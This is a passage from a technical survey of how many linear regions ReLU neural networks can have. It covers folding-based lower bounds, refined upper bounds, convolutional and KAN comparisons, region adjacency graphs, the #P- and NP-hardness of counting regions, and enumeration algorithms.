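Each activation region is convex, even though a bent hyperplane can enclose an area or split into disconnected pieces. Within a first-layer cell, the second layer's boundaries are flat, so they cut the cell into convex parts. Each later layer divides the existing parts in the same way.

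### Folding

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains the growth with depth by comparing a layer to a fold. If a layer sends two parts of input space to the same outputs, later layers process both parts identically, so every boundary they create in one also appears in the other. In the same way, a line drawn on a folded sheet of paper shows up in several places when the sheet is opened.

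Four first-layer ReLU units can compute $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. This folds the plane along both axes and lays the four quadrants on top of one another. A second-layer unit whose input is $|x_1|+|x_2|-1$ makes one straight cut in the folded plane, which becomes the four sides of a square when the plane is unfolded.

The tent map is a fold of the unit interval that takes only two units:

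$$T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right)$$

Two ReLU units can produce the tent map $T$ on $[0,1]$ as a weighted sum of their outputs. $T$ rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the right half, so it maps each half onto the whole interval. The next layer's weights can include the sum because it is linear in the two outputs, so a second layer can apply $T$ again to the result. The composition $T(T(x))$ peaks where $T(x)=\tfrac12$, at $x=\tfrac14$ and $x=\tfrac34$. Applying $T$ a third time gives peaks at $\tfrac18$, $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac58$ and $\tfrac78$.

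Each layer makes twice as many cuts as the layer before it. Ten layers make $1+2+4+\dots+512=1{,}023$ cuts inside the interval, so the network has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ linear pieces there. If the same 20 units form a single layer, each switches at one point, so there are at most 21 pieces. Both networks have 61 weights and biases. A single hidden layer would need 1,023 units to match the deep network.

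The deep network's 1,024 pieces depend strongly on one another. Each has slope $1{,}024$ or $-1{,}024$, and 61 parameters could not set so many slopes separately. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this dependence may help deep networks generalise, but they don't test the idea.

### Lower bounds from repeated folds

The tent map is the two-unit case of a more general fold. With $p$ units,

$$\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)+2\max(0,x-2)-\dots\pm2\max(0,x-p+1)$$

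zigzags between 0 and 1, and it maps each of the $p$ intervals from 0 to $p$ onto the unit interval. For $d$ inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide a layer of $m$ units into $d$ groups of $\lfloor m/d\rfloor$ (the brackets mean rounding down) and let each group fold one coordinate. The layer then maps $\lfloor m/d\rfloor^d$ cubes onto a single cube.

If the first $L-1$ layers all fold in this way, the number of cubes multiplies from layer to layer. The last layer cuts the final cube with $m_L$ hyperplanes in general position, which gives $R(m_L,d)$ cells, and each of these cells appears in every copy. An architecture with widths $m_1,\dots,m_L$, none smaller than $d$, can therefore reach at least this many regions:

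$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor\frac{m_l}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)R(m_L,d)$$

Pascanu and colleagues had proved a weaker bound the year before, with $\lfloor m_l/d\rfloor$ in place of $\lfloor m_l/d\rfloor^d$. The two bounds are equal for one input, but with ten inputs and layers of 20 units, each extra layer multiplies the older bound by 2 and the newer one by 1,024.

For fixed $d$ and equal widths $m$, the newer bound grows exponentially with $L$. A single layer with the same total of $Lm$ units has at most about $(Lm)^d/d!$ cells, which is polynomial in $L$.

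These constructions use carefully chosen weights, but Montúfar and colleagues point out that small enough changes to the weights leave at least as many regions, because every region has some volume. If weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded set that contains the chosen ones, the probability of getting at least this many regions is therefore positive, though it may be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, at random initialisation, the average number of regions along a line grows only linearly with the number of units.

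### Upper bounds and the dimension that survives

With $N$ units in total there are at most $2^N$ activation patterns, and so at most $2^N$ regions. Counting layer by layer gives a much better bound. Inside a region of the first $l-1$ layers, the $m_l$ units of layer $l$ switch along flat hyperplanes, so they cut the region into at most $R(m_l,d)$ pieces. If an earlier layer has fewer than $d$ units, everything after it depends on fewer than $d$ numbers, and the smaller number replaces $d$. Guido Montúfar's bound from 2017, which Serra and colleagues take as their starting point, multiplies these counts:

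$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}R(m_l,d_l),\qquad d_l=\min(d,m_1,\dots,m_l)$$

For fixed $d$ and equal widths $m$, this grows like $m^{Ld}$ as $m$ increases. The 2014 lower bound grows with the same power of $m$, so the two differ only by a factor that depends on $d$ and $L$.

The refinement by Serra and colleagues uses the fact that a ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off. In a region where only $a$ units of a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most $a$ directions. Later layers cannot restore the lost directions, so their cuts in that region have at most $a$ independent directions.

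Consider two inputs, two first-layer units and six second-layer units. The first layer makes four cells, and the second layer treats them differently:

- Where both first-layer units are on, the second layer still receives two independent numbers. Its six lines cut this cell into at most $R(6,2)=22$ regions.
- In each of the two cells where one unit is on, the second layer receives one varying number. Its six boundaries are parallel there and make at most 7 regions.
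- Where both are off, the second layer receives a constant and can't cut the cell at all.

The total is $22+7+7+1=37$, whereas the 2017 formula, which uses 22 regions for each of the four cells, gives 88. The network can reach 37 if, in the plane of first-layer outputs, the $i$-th second-layer line passes through $(i,0)$ and $(0,7-i)$, for $i$ from 1 to 6. Every two of these lines cross inside the positive quadrant, no three meet at a point, and each meets both positive axes.

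For a general architecture, let $j_l$ be the number of units that are off in layer $l$. The refined bound is

$$\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_L}\binom{m_1}{j_1}\cdots\binom{m_L}{j_L}$$

where each $j_l$ runs from 0 up to the smallest of $d$, $m_l$ and the earlier differences $m_1-j_1,\dots,m_{l-1}-j_{l-1}$. Those differences are the numbers of units still on in the earlier layers. Of the $2^{m_l}$ conceivable patterns in a layer, geometry allows only some to occur, and the bound assumes that these are the ones with the fewest units off. This choice preserves as many dimensions as possible, so it can only overestimate the number of regions.

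The next table applies all four bounds to networks with two inputs and eight units split between two layers. The lower bounds do not apply to the last row because its first layer is narrower than the input. A single layer of eight units in general position has exactly 37 cells, and the number of conceivable patterns is 256 in every case.

| Widths | Lower bound, 2013 | Lower bound, 2014 | Upper bound, 2017 | Upper bound, 2018 |
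|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 4 | 22 | 44 | 121 | 121 |
| 6, then 2 | 12 | 36 | 88 | 88 |
| 2, then 6 | 22 | 22 | 88 | 37 |
| 1, then 7 | – | – | 16 | 9 |

Two layers of four units can divide the plane into at least 44 regions, compared with a maximum of 37 for a single layer of eight. With only two units in the first layer, the second layer gives no advantage over a single layer of the same total size. With one unit in the first layer, half of the plane stays undivided, and all later boundaries in the other half are parallel lines. Making the later layers wider or adding more of them cannot change this, because they depend only on the single number that the first layer outputs.

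A narrow layer near the input lowers the bound on the number of regions more than an equally narrow layer further on, because it restricts more of the later layers. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. They found a similar asymmetry in small networks trained to classify MNIST digits, with 22 hidden units divided between two layers.

The lower and upper bounds can still be far apart. Serra and colleagues draw a network with two inputs and three layers of two units each that has 20 regions. For this architecture, the 2014 lower bound is 4, the 2017 upper bound is 64 and the refined upper bound is 30.

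With a single input, the exact maximum is known. If every layer has at least three units, it is

$$(m_1+1)(m_2+1)\cdots(m_L+1)$$

The folds described above fall short of this because each layer's output is constant to the left of zero, and later layers can't cut that piece. Serra and colleagues chose weights for which the output varies on all $m_l+1$ pieces and covers a common interval on each. Ten layers of three units can then produce $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ regions, compared with 31 for one layer of 30 units. For $d$ inputs, the same idea improves the lower bound by replacing $\lfloor m_l/d\rfloor$ with $\lfloor m_l/d\rfloor+1$ when every layer has at least $3d$ units.

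### When a shallow network has more regions

The advantage of depth depends on having more units than inputs. If the total number of units $N$ is at most the number of inputs $d$, a single layer can produce all $2^N$ patterns, as we saw when counting cells. A deep network with $N$ units produces fewer, because wherever every first-layer unit is off, the second layer receives a constant and has only one pattern.

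Serra and colleagues prove that when $d\ge Lm$, the maximum number of regions is strictly smaller for a network with $L\ge2$ layers of $m$ units than for one layer of $Lm$ units. The ratio of the deep network's maximum to the single layer's tends to zero as $L$ grows. For two layers of widths $m_1$ and $m_2$, neither larger than $d$, their bound simplifies to $R(m_1+m_2,m_1)$, the cell count for a single layer of $m_1+m_2$ units with only $m_1$ input dimensions.

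With 20 inputs and two layers of ten units, the bound is 616,666. One layer of 20 units reaches 1,048,576.

Image inputs often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so this case is not unusual for small networks. It does not contradict the earlier results, which hold $d$ fixed while the network grows. When $d$ is large, both kinds of network can have exponentially many regions, so the comparison is between two very large numbers.

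### Convolutional and maxout layers

The hyperplanes of a convolutional layer are not in general position, because a filter's output at one patch depends only on the inputs in that patch. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact maximum number of linear regions for one convolutional layer.

In the smallest example, the input is a row of three numbers and each filter covers two neighbouring ones, so it fits in two positions. With $q$ filters, the maximum number of regions is $q^3+q^2+q+1$. For eight filters this is 585, while a fully connected layer with 16 units and three inputs can have up to 697. The difference arises because three hyperplanes from the same filter position involve only two of the three coordinates, so they cannot meet in a single point, whereas three planes in general position do. There are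 $\binom83=56$ such triples at each of the two positions, and each lowers the maximum by one, giving $697-112=585$.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that filters with weights drawn from a continuous distribution reach the maximum number of regions with probability 1. Weight sharing therefore adds no coincidences beyond those that the patches make unavoidable.

They extend the folding argument and the layer product to several convolutional layers, but the resulting bounds can be far apart. For a two-layer example with four inputs, two filters in the first layer and eight in the second, the lower bound is 4,680 regions and the upper bound is 819,115. They sampled two billion inputs and found 4,822 regions, though sampling can miss small ones. They conclude that convolutional networks can have more regions than fully connected ones with about the same number of parameters. This is plausible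 because a filter adds a hyperplane for every patch, while its weights count only once.

A single maxout unit outputs the largest of $k$ affine functions, so it can have $k$ linear pieces. Montúfar and colleagues show that $L$ layers of $d$ such units can produce at least $k^{L-1+d}$ regions, which is again exponential in depth. For an upper bound, Serra and colleagues extend each possible boundary between two of the $k$ functions to a full hyperplane, so each unit counts as $k(k-1)/2$ hyperplanes in the layer product. Their refinement for ReLU networks mostly does not apply here, because a maxout unit has no off state in which its output must be constant.

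### Equal parameter budgets

Comparing networks by their number of units favours deep networks, since the connections between two layers of $m$ units need $m^2$ weights. Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, instead allow each network at most $\Lambda$ parameters and choose the widths that give the most regions. For fixed $d$ and $L$, the maximum for ReLU networks grows like

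$$\Lambda^{d\lceil L/2\rceil}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. One and two hidden layers therefore have the same exponent, $d$. Two adjacent layers can't both have a width proportional to $\Lambda$, because the number of weights between them is the product of their widths. With three layers, the first and third can be wide if the middle one stays narrow, which raises the exponent to $2d$.

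Su and Liu compare this with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which put an adjustable function of one variable on each connection and add the results at each node. In the version they study, each of these functions is piecewise linear with at most $k$ segments. The points where the slope changes, called knots, are adjustable too, and each connection counts as $2k$ parameters. With $L$ layers, the maximum number of regions grows like $\Lambda^{dL}$. A KAN can keep its widths fixed and use its parameters for more segments in every layer.

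For example, a KAN with two inputs, two hidden nodes, one output and ten segments per connection has 120 parameters. Su and Liu prove that its maximum number of regions is between 10,000 and 36,100. A ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers and at most 120 parameters can have no more than 1,738 regions under the refined bound, which reaches this value when the hidden layers have widths 6 and 12.

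The advantage depends on how the parameters are counted. Su and Liu also show that one hidden ReLU layer followed by an affine layer can represent each KAN layer exactly. A ReLU network with narrow affine layers between its hidden layers could therefore avoid the large weight matrices and grow at the same rate as the KAN. Their comparison excludes such networks because it requires neighbouring ReLU layers to be fully connected.

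### How the regions adjoin

Gaines and Bi represent each region by a node of a graph and connect two nodes when their regions share a wall of dimension $d-1$. They prove that, in fully connected ReLU networks of any width and depth, a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average for all weights except a set of measure zero.

In a network with ten inputs and a million units, each region satisfies a million inequalities, but the regions have at most 20 walls on average. This was already known for hyperplane arrangements, which correspond to networks with one hidden layer. For an arrangement in $d$ dimensions, the average tends to $2d$ as the number of hyperplanes grows, or to $2(d-1)$ if the arrangement is central.

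The proof adds one bent hyperplane at a time. Let $V$ be the number of regions and $E$ the number of walls. Each wall borders two regions, so the average number of neighbours is $2E/V$, and it is enough to show that $E\le dV$. Suppose a new unit in the last layer has a bent hyperplane made of $w$ flat pieces.

- Each piece splits one region, so $V$ rises by $w$ and $dV$ rises by $dw$.
- The $w$ pieces are new walls. The bent hyperplane also splits some old walls, one for each place where two of its pieces meet.
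- The bent hyperplane is itself a partitioned space of dimension $d-1$, with its pieces as regions and these meeting places as walls. By the same result one dimension lower, there are at most $(d-1)w$ meeting places.

So $E$ rises by at most $w+(d-1)w=dw$, and the inequality still holds. In one dimension it holds because an interval has at most two ends. In the hexagon example, the three lines make 7 regions and 9 walls. The hexagon adds 6 regions, 6 new walls and 6 splits of old walls, for a total of 13 regions and 21 walls. The average number of neighbours rises from $18/7\approx2.6$ to $42/13\approx3.2$, still below 4.

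A second result bounds the diameter of the graph, which is the largest number of walls that the shortest route between two regions may have to cross. The diameter is at most $(m+1)^L$, where $m$ is the largest width. This holds because the network is a function of one number along a straight line between points in any two regions, so the line passes through at most $(m_1+1)\cdots(m_L+1)$ regions. The bound does not depend on the input dimension, even though more inputs can create many more regions.

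Gaines and Bi tested both results on networks trained to separate three clusters of random points, and listed every region. The table gives their averages for networks with four hidden layers of 16 units each.

| Inputs $d$ | Regions | Average neighbours | Limit $2d$ | Estimated diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 3.94 | 4 | 81 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 5.91 | 6 | 82 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 8 | 76 |
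| 5 | 5,030,000 | 9.80 | 10 | 71 |

The number of regions grows more than two-thousandfold while the diameter hardly changes. The diameters are rough, since each is the midpoint between an upper and a lower estimate. For four hyperplanes in four dimensions, the midpoint is 5.5, but the true diameter is 4. All the values in the table are still far below the theoretical limit of $17^4=83{,}521$.

In networks trained on California house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10, regions that contained training points tended to have more than $2d$ neighbours, which is more than the average region has. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Gaines and Bi examined only the last layers, which act on five or ten hidden features. For house prices and CIFAR-10, they stopped the search after eight million regions, so those comparisons cover only part of the partition. They don't have a full explanation, but size may contribute,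 because a data point is more likely to fall in a large region, and large regions may have more walls.

The graph also gives a better measure of the distance between two inputs than the number of bits in which their activation patterns differ. In the one-input example, the second-layer unit is on at both $x=-1$ and $x=2$, so its bit is the same at both points, but any route between them has to cross that unit's boundary twice.

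## Counting the regions of a given network

The bounds in the previous section give the largest number of regions an architecture can have with any weights. A given network may have far fewer. Counting them requires a precise definition of a region, and researchers have used several definitions that give different counts.

### Six definitions

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a linear region across 22 papers. The last column of the table gives the number of regions under each definition for one of their examples.

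| Name | Definition | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | A piece in the smallest possible division of input space into convex polyhedra on which $f$ is affine | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which $f$ is affine | 3 |
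| Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set of full dimension on which $f$ is affine | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest set of full dimension on which $f$ is affine, connected or not | 3 |

The numbers of activation regions and proper activation regions depend on the network's units. The other four counts depend only on the function $f$, so they are equal for any two networks that compute the same function.

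The example has inputs $s$ and $t$, two hidden layers of three units and no biases. The first layer computes $h_1=\max(0,s)$, $h_2=\max(0,t)$ and $h_3=\max(0,-t)$. The second layer's units receive $h_2-h_1-h_3$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the output is the first of these units minus the second plus the third. The network therefore computes $f(s,t)=\max(-t,\min(0,-s))$. Each pattern has six bits, three for the first layer followed by three for the second.

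| Pattern | Inputs | $f(s,t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 010110 | $s\le0,\ t>0$ | $0$ |
| 000000 | $s\le0,\ t=0$ | $0$ |
| 001001 | $s\le0,\ t<0$ | $-t$ |
| 101001 | $s>0,\ t<0$ | $-t$ |
| 100000 | $s>0,\ t=0$ | $0$ |
| 110010 | $0<t\le s$ | $-t$ |
| 110110 | $0<s<t$ | $-s$ |

Two of the seven patterns occur only on rays, which leaves five proper activation regions. Three of these have $f=-t$, and together they fill a 225-degree wedge. The wedge is not convex, so covering it takes two convex pieces, and the convex count is four. The cut between the two pieces can run along the negative $t$-axis or many other rays, so many choices of pieces achieve this minimum. If regions need not be convex, the whole wedge is one region and the count is three.

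The last three definitions give different counts for other functions. The function $\max(0,s)+\max(0,-t)-\max(0,s-t)$ is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants count as two open connected regions but one closed connected region, so the function has six open connected regions and five closed connected regions. A function of one input that is zero up to 0, rises until 1, falls back to zero at 2 and stays there has four connected regions but three affine regions.

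For every network, each count in the first table is at most as large as the count in the row above it. Serra and colleagues called activation regions and connected regions essentially the same except in a few degenerate cases. The hexagon example in the previous section shows that the two can also differ without any coincidence among the weights, so that small changes to the weights don't remove the difference. If the network's output is a multiple of its one second-layer unit, the output is constant inside the hexagon, where that unit is off. The seven activation regions there form one connected region, so the network has 13 proper activation regions but only seven open connected regions.

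Closed connected regions have caused several errors, because such a region can continue along a thin slice through another region. Leo Zanotti (2025) gave the example

$$\min\bigl(t,\ \max(-1,-s),\ \max(3-2s,-s)\bigr)$$

This function equals $-s$ on two separate areas, one with $s\le1$ and the other with $s\ge3$. It also equals $-s$ on the segment from $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-3)$, which runs through the interior of the area where it equals $t$. The segment joins the two areas into one closed connected region.

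Stargalla and colleagues trace two errors to this effect. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022) stated that two closed connected regions overlap only at their boundaries, but this is true only of the closures of open connected regions. Yuan Wang's 2022 algorithm was meant to count closed connected regions by merging activation regions that touch and have the same affine function, but merging cannot find a segment like Zanotti's. The algorithm correctly counts open connected regions if it is changed slightly to merge only full-dimensional regions that share a wall.

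Zanotti claimed that every piece in a smallest possible collection of open connected pieces must be maximal. An affine function on the plane gives a counterexample. The plane with one point removed is a smallest collection by itself, but it is not maximal because the point can be added back. The conference version of Stargalla and colleagues' paper contained a related error, which ChatGPT pointed out during proofreading.

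### How hard counting is

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. #P is the class of problems of counting such proofs. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard or #P-hard problem has such an algorithm.

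With one hidden layer, it is easy to tell whether a network has more than one region. For activation regions, the answer is yes whenever some unit has a nonzero weight vector. Under the other definitions that depend only on $f$, the question is whether $f$ has a crease anywhere. Stargalla and colleagues group the units that share a hyperplane. Within a group, each unit's weights and bias are a multiple $c_i$ of those of one chosen unit, and the gradient jumps across the hyperplane cancel exactly when

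$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,|c_i|=0$$

The function is affine if this holds for every group, and a computer can check all the groups in polynomial time.

Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof starts from Nathan Linial's 1986 result that counting the cells of a hyperplane arrangement is #P-hard. Take a graph with vertices $1,\dots,d$ and, for each edge between $i$ and $j$, the hyperplane $u_i=u_j$. A point off these hyperplanes gives every edge a direction, from the smaller coordinate to the larger. The cells therefore correspond to the ways of directing all the edges without creating a cycle, and counting those is #P-hard. (The arrangement with 24 cells in the section on counting cells comes from the graph that joins all pairs of four vertices.)

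To turn a central arrangement into a network, choose a point $x^*$ that lies on none of the hyperplanes, point each perpendicular vector $w_i$ towards its side, and let

$$f(x)=\sum_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x)$$

Each cell is an activation region. Inputs on the hyperplanes add no further patterns, because moving such an input slightly in the direction $-x^*$ puts it in a cell with the same pattern. It remains to show that no two cells have the same affine function.

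Suppose two cells had equal gradients. Let $A$ be the set of units that are active only in the first cell, and $B$ the set of units that are active only in the second. Units active in both cells add the same amount to each gradient, so the remaining sums would have to agree:

$$\sum_{i\in A}w_i=\sum_{i\in B}w_i$$

For a point $y$ in the first cell, $w_i\cdot y$ is positive for every term on the left and negative for every term on the right, so the two sums cannot be equal. All six counts therefore equal the number of cells, and an algorithm that counted regions would also count cells. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of cells to within a polynomial factor, so how hard it is to approximate the number of regions is an open question for one hidden layer.

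It is NP-hard to decide whether $f$ has more than one region, even with only two hidden layers. The proof uses the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $d$ variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". With true written as 1 and false as 0, one ReLU unit per clause computes a penalty, which is the larger of 0 and 1 minus the sum of the clause's terms, where "not $x_2$" counts as $1-x_2$. At a corner of the cube $[0,1]^d$, the penalty is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise.

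Penalties alone are not enough, because fractional inputs can avoid them. No assignment satisfies all four possible clauses on two variables, yet at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ every penalty is zero. Stargalla and colleagues therefore also subtract the distance of each coordinate from the nearer of 0 and 1, which a few ReLU units can compute:

$$f(x)=\max\Bigl(0,\ \varepsilon-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\operatorname{dist}(x_i,\{0,1\})-\text{penalties}\Bigr),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{d+1}$$

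The function can be positive only where every coordinate is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. Near a corner that violates a clause, that clause's penalty is at least $1-d\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, so the function is zero. At a corner that satisfies every clause, the function equals $\varepsilon$. The network therefore has more than one region exactly when the clauses have a solution. Wang had proved this kind of hardness only for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs.

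The same construction shows that it is hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function when they have the same number of hidden layers and at least two each. A polynomial-time test exists for networks with one hidden layer.

A third hidden layer can turn the bumps at the satisfying corners into identical pyramids, each with $2^d$ sloping faces. If the clauses have $k$ solutions, the network has exactly $1+k\,2^d$ open connected regions, so counting the regions also gives the number of solutions. An estimate accurate to within a factor smaller than $2^d+1$ would distinguish no solutions from at least one, so computing such an estimate is NP-hard too. For two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues add up $r$ copies of the SAT network, each with its own inputs. The sum has one region if the clauses have no solution and at least $2^r$ otherwise. Approximating the count to within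 an exponentially large factor is therefore NP-hard here as well, though the factor is somewhat smaller. These results cover the four definitions based on $f$.

Activation regions and affine regions can both be counted using only polynomial memory, but the methods below take exponential time. To count activation regions, an algorithm can go through all conceivable patterns, test each and keep only a running total. To count affine regions, it also has to avoid counting the same affine function twice, and a list of the functions found so far could be exponentially long. Stargalla and colleagues instead go through every affine function whose coefficients are short enough to occur and check whether any pattern produces it. They don't know of any algorithm for counting convex regions that is certain to finish.

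### From region to neighbour

Counting regions is computationally hard in the worst case, but many networks have few enough regions to list. A common method moves from one region to the next through their shared walls. It relies on linear programs, which maximise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves these quickly.

Gaines and Bi's algorithm starts from the activation pattern of any input. The pattern gives one inequality per unit, but most of them follow from the others and so form no wall of the region. To test a unit, the algorithm loosens its inequality slightly and finds how far a point can move in that direction while satisfying the rest. If the point can cross the original boundary, the unit forms a wall, and flipping its bit gives the pattern of a neighbouring region. The algorithm adds each new pattern to a queue and continues until the queue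 is empty.

This takes one linear program per unit for every region. The networks in the previous section with five inputs and 64 units had about five million regions each, so each network needs roughly 320 million linear programs. Since their regions have fewer than ten walls on average, most of the programs only show that a unit forms no wall.

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this work by going layer by layer inside a bounded region of input space. The algorithm finds which first-layer hyperplanes cross the region, then lists the cells by moving from one to the next through shared walls. Each cell becomes the starting region for the next layer, whose boundaries are flat inside it. A unit whose boundary misses the cell is always on or always off there, so the search can ignore it. In the hexagon example, the second-layer unit's boundary misses the triangle, so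 the search does not split that cell.

The search finds every cell. Because the starting region is convex, a straight line between points in any two cells stays inside it. After a small shift of one endpoint if necessary, the line crosses the hyperplanes one at a time, so the search can get from either cell to the other by moving between neighbours. If $m$ hyperplanes cross a starting region and divide it into $c$ cells, the search solves on the order of $mc$ linear programs.

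Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) run such searches in parallel in *Hyperlyve*. The cells inside one first-layer cell never overlap those inside another, so processors can search different first-layer cells without sharing a list of visited regions. Their program also uses the Quickhull algorithm to find all the walls and corners of a region together, instead of testing each unit separately. This works best with few inputs, because the worst-case computation grows exponentially with their number.

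They compared the program with two earlier tools, RPM and Relucent, on a 64-core processor with a one-hour limit. The table shows results for six of their eight networks, with times in seconds and regions counted inside a bounded domain.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
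| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

Yarbrough and colleagues advertise a speed-up of more than 150 times, measured against Relucent on ACAS Xu. Their program is 44 times as fast as RPM on the same network, but slightly slower than RPM on L-Index and LunarLander. Running time depends much more on the number of regions than on the number of units. LunarLander and Rejoin both have eight inputs, but Rejoin has four times as many units and almost 9,000 times as many regions.

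The program is meant to prove that a physical system returns to rest. It can do this with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every path the system can take. When a ReLU network represents this function, the function's gradient is constant in each region, so the program can check the regions separately. For a ten-variable model of an epidemic, a network with 107 regions was enough, and training and checking it took 77 seconds. The check leaves out a tiny cube around the resting point.

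Both 2026 papers define a region as a largest connected set on which the function is affine, but their algorithms list activation regions and don't merge neighbours with the same function. This doesn't affect a stability proof, which only needs every piece to satisfy the stability condition, but it can greatly inflate a count. When the clauses in the SAT construction have no solution, the function is zero everywhere and has one region, but the units that measure distances divide input space into at least $4^d$ activation regions. A search that moves between regions by crossing their walls would have to visit all of them.

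### Counting with binary variables

Serra and colleagues obtained the first exact counts for trained networks by a different route, mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit receives $a$ and outputs $h$. They introduce a binary variable $z$ for its state and a second variable $\bar h$ for the output it would have if its sign were reversed:

$$a=h-\bar h,\qquad 0\le h\le Mz,\qquad 0\le\bar h\le M(1-z)$$

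Here $M$ is larger than any value $|a|$ can take. Such a number exists if the network's inputs lie in a bounded box. If $z=1$, then $\bar h=0$ and the unit outputs $a$. If $z=0$, the output is zero and $a$ cannot be positive. The activation patterns are the lists of binary values that satisfy all the constraints. A solver finds them by fixing one variable at a time and discarding choices that cannot satisfy the constraints.

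On a boundary, $a=0$ and both values of $z$ are allowed, so the solver could count patterns that don't occur. Serra and colleagues prevent this by having the solver maximise the smallest output among the active units and accept only patterns for which this maximum is positive.

They used the method to count the regions of the small MNIST networks from the previous section, over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The median running time for networks with 19 units in the first layer and three in the second was about 450,000 times that for networks with one and 21.

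Engineers use the same constraints to optimise over a trained network, for example when it stands in for a slow simulation of a chemical process. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, argue that the number of regions affects how long the optimisation takes, because each region corresponds to a combination of binary values that the solver may have to consider. They reduce the number by shifting biases until units that are almost always on or off become constant, and by merging units with similar activation patterns. In a design problem with three such networks, this cut computing time by 40% to 50% and kept the solutions within 1% of the reference.

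## How many regions networks have in practice

A 2014 lower bound by Montúfar and colleagues shows that a ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units can have more than 34 million regions if its weights are carefully chosen. With ordinary random weights, the same network has about 4,600. Training usually changes this number by a small factor, and on some tasks reduces it.

### The average over random weights

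Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number of activation regions when the weights and biases are random. Suppose the network has $N$ units in total and $d$ inputs, with $N\ge d$. In any sufficiently large cube of input space, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!}$$

where $T$ depends on the distribution of the weights and biases. Depth can affect this bound only through $T$, whereas it appears in the exponent of the worst-case bounds. The theorem has four assumptions:

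- The weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases given the weights.
- No two connections share a weight, which rules out convolutional layers.
- Gradients are moderate on average. For every unit, every input and every $m\ge1$, the mean of the gradient's length to the power $m$ is at most $C_{\text{grad}}^m$.
- The biases are spread out. Given all the other weights and biases, the joint density of any $k$ biases is at most $C_{\text{bias}}^k$.

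The idea of the proof is easiest to see on a line. Write a unit's input as $z(x)-b$, so that the unit switches where $z(x)$ crosses the level $b$. The number of regions on a segment is at most one more than the total number of crossings. When $x$ moves a short distance $dx$, $z$ moves by $|z'(x)|\,dx$. The probability that the random level $b$ lies in this short interval is $\rho(z(x))\,|z'(x)|\,dx$, where $\rho$ is the density of $b$. The unit's expected number of crossings is therefore

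$$\int\rho(z(x))\,|z'(x)|\,dx\;\le\;C_{\text{bias}}\int|z'(x)|\,dx$$

On average over the weights, the right-hand side is at most $C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}$ times the length of the segment. Summing over the units gives a bound on the number of regions that grows linearly with $N$, whichever layers the units are in.

The input of a unit in a late layer can still rise and fall many times. But small swings rarely cross the level set by a random bias, so crossing it many times usually takes wide swings, and these require steep gradients like those of the repeated tent map.

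For higher dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick argue by scaling that about $N$ regions per unit of length suggests about $N^d$ per unit of volume. The $d!$ comes from counting corners, the points where $d$ bent hyperplanes meet. There are at most $N^d/d!$ ways to choose the $d$ units, and each choice contributes a limited number of corners per unit of volume on average. Each corner touches at most $2^d$ regions, a factor that $T$ can absorb.

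Under the usual initialisation, the gradients of the units' inputs have the same spread in every layer, so a unit in a late layer should add about as many regions as one in an early layer. Hanin and Rolnick therefore expected a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs to have about $N^d/d!$ regions in the whole input space, roughly as many as a single layer of $N$ units has. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this is $96^2/2=4{,}608$.

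### Counts during training

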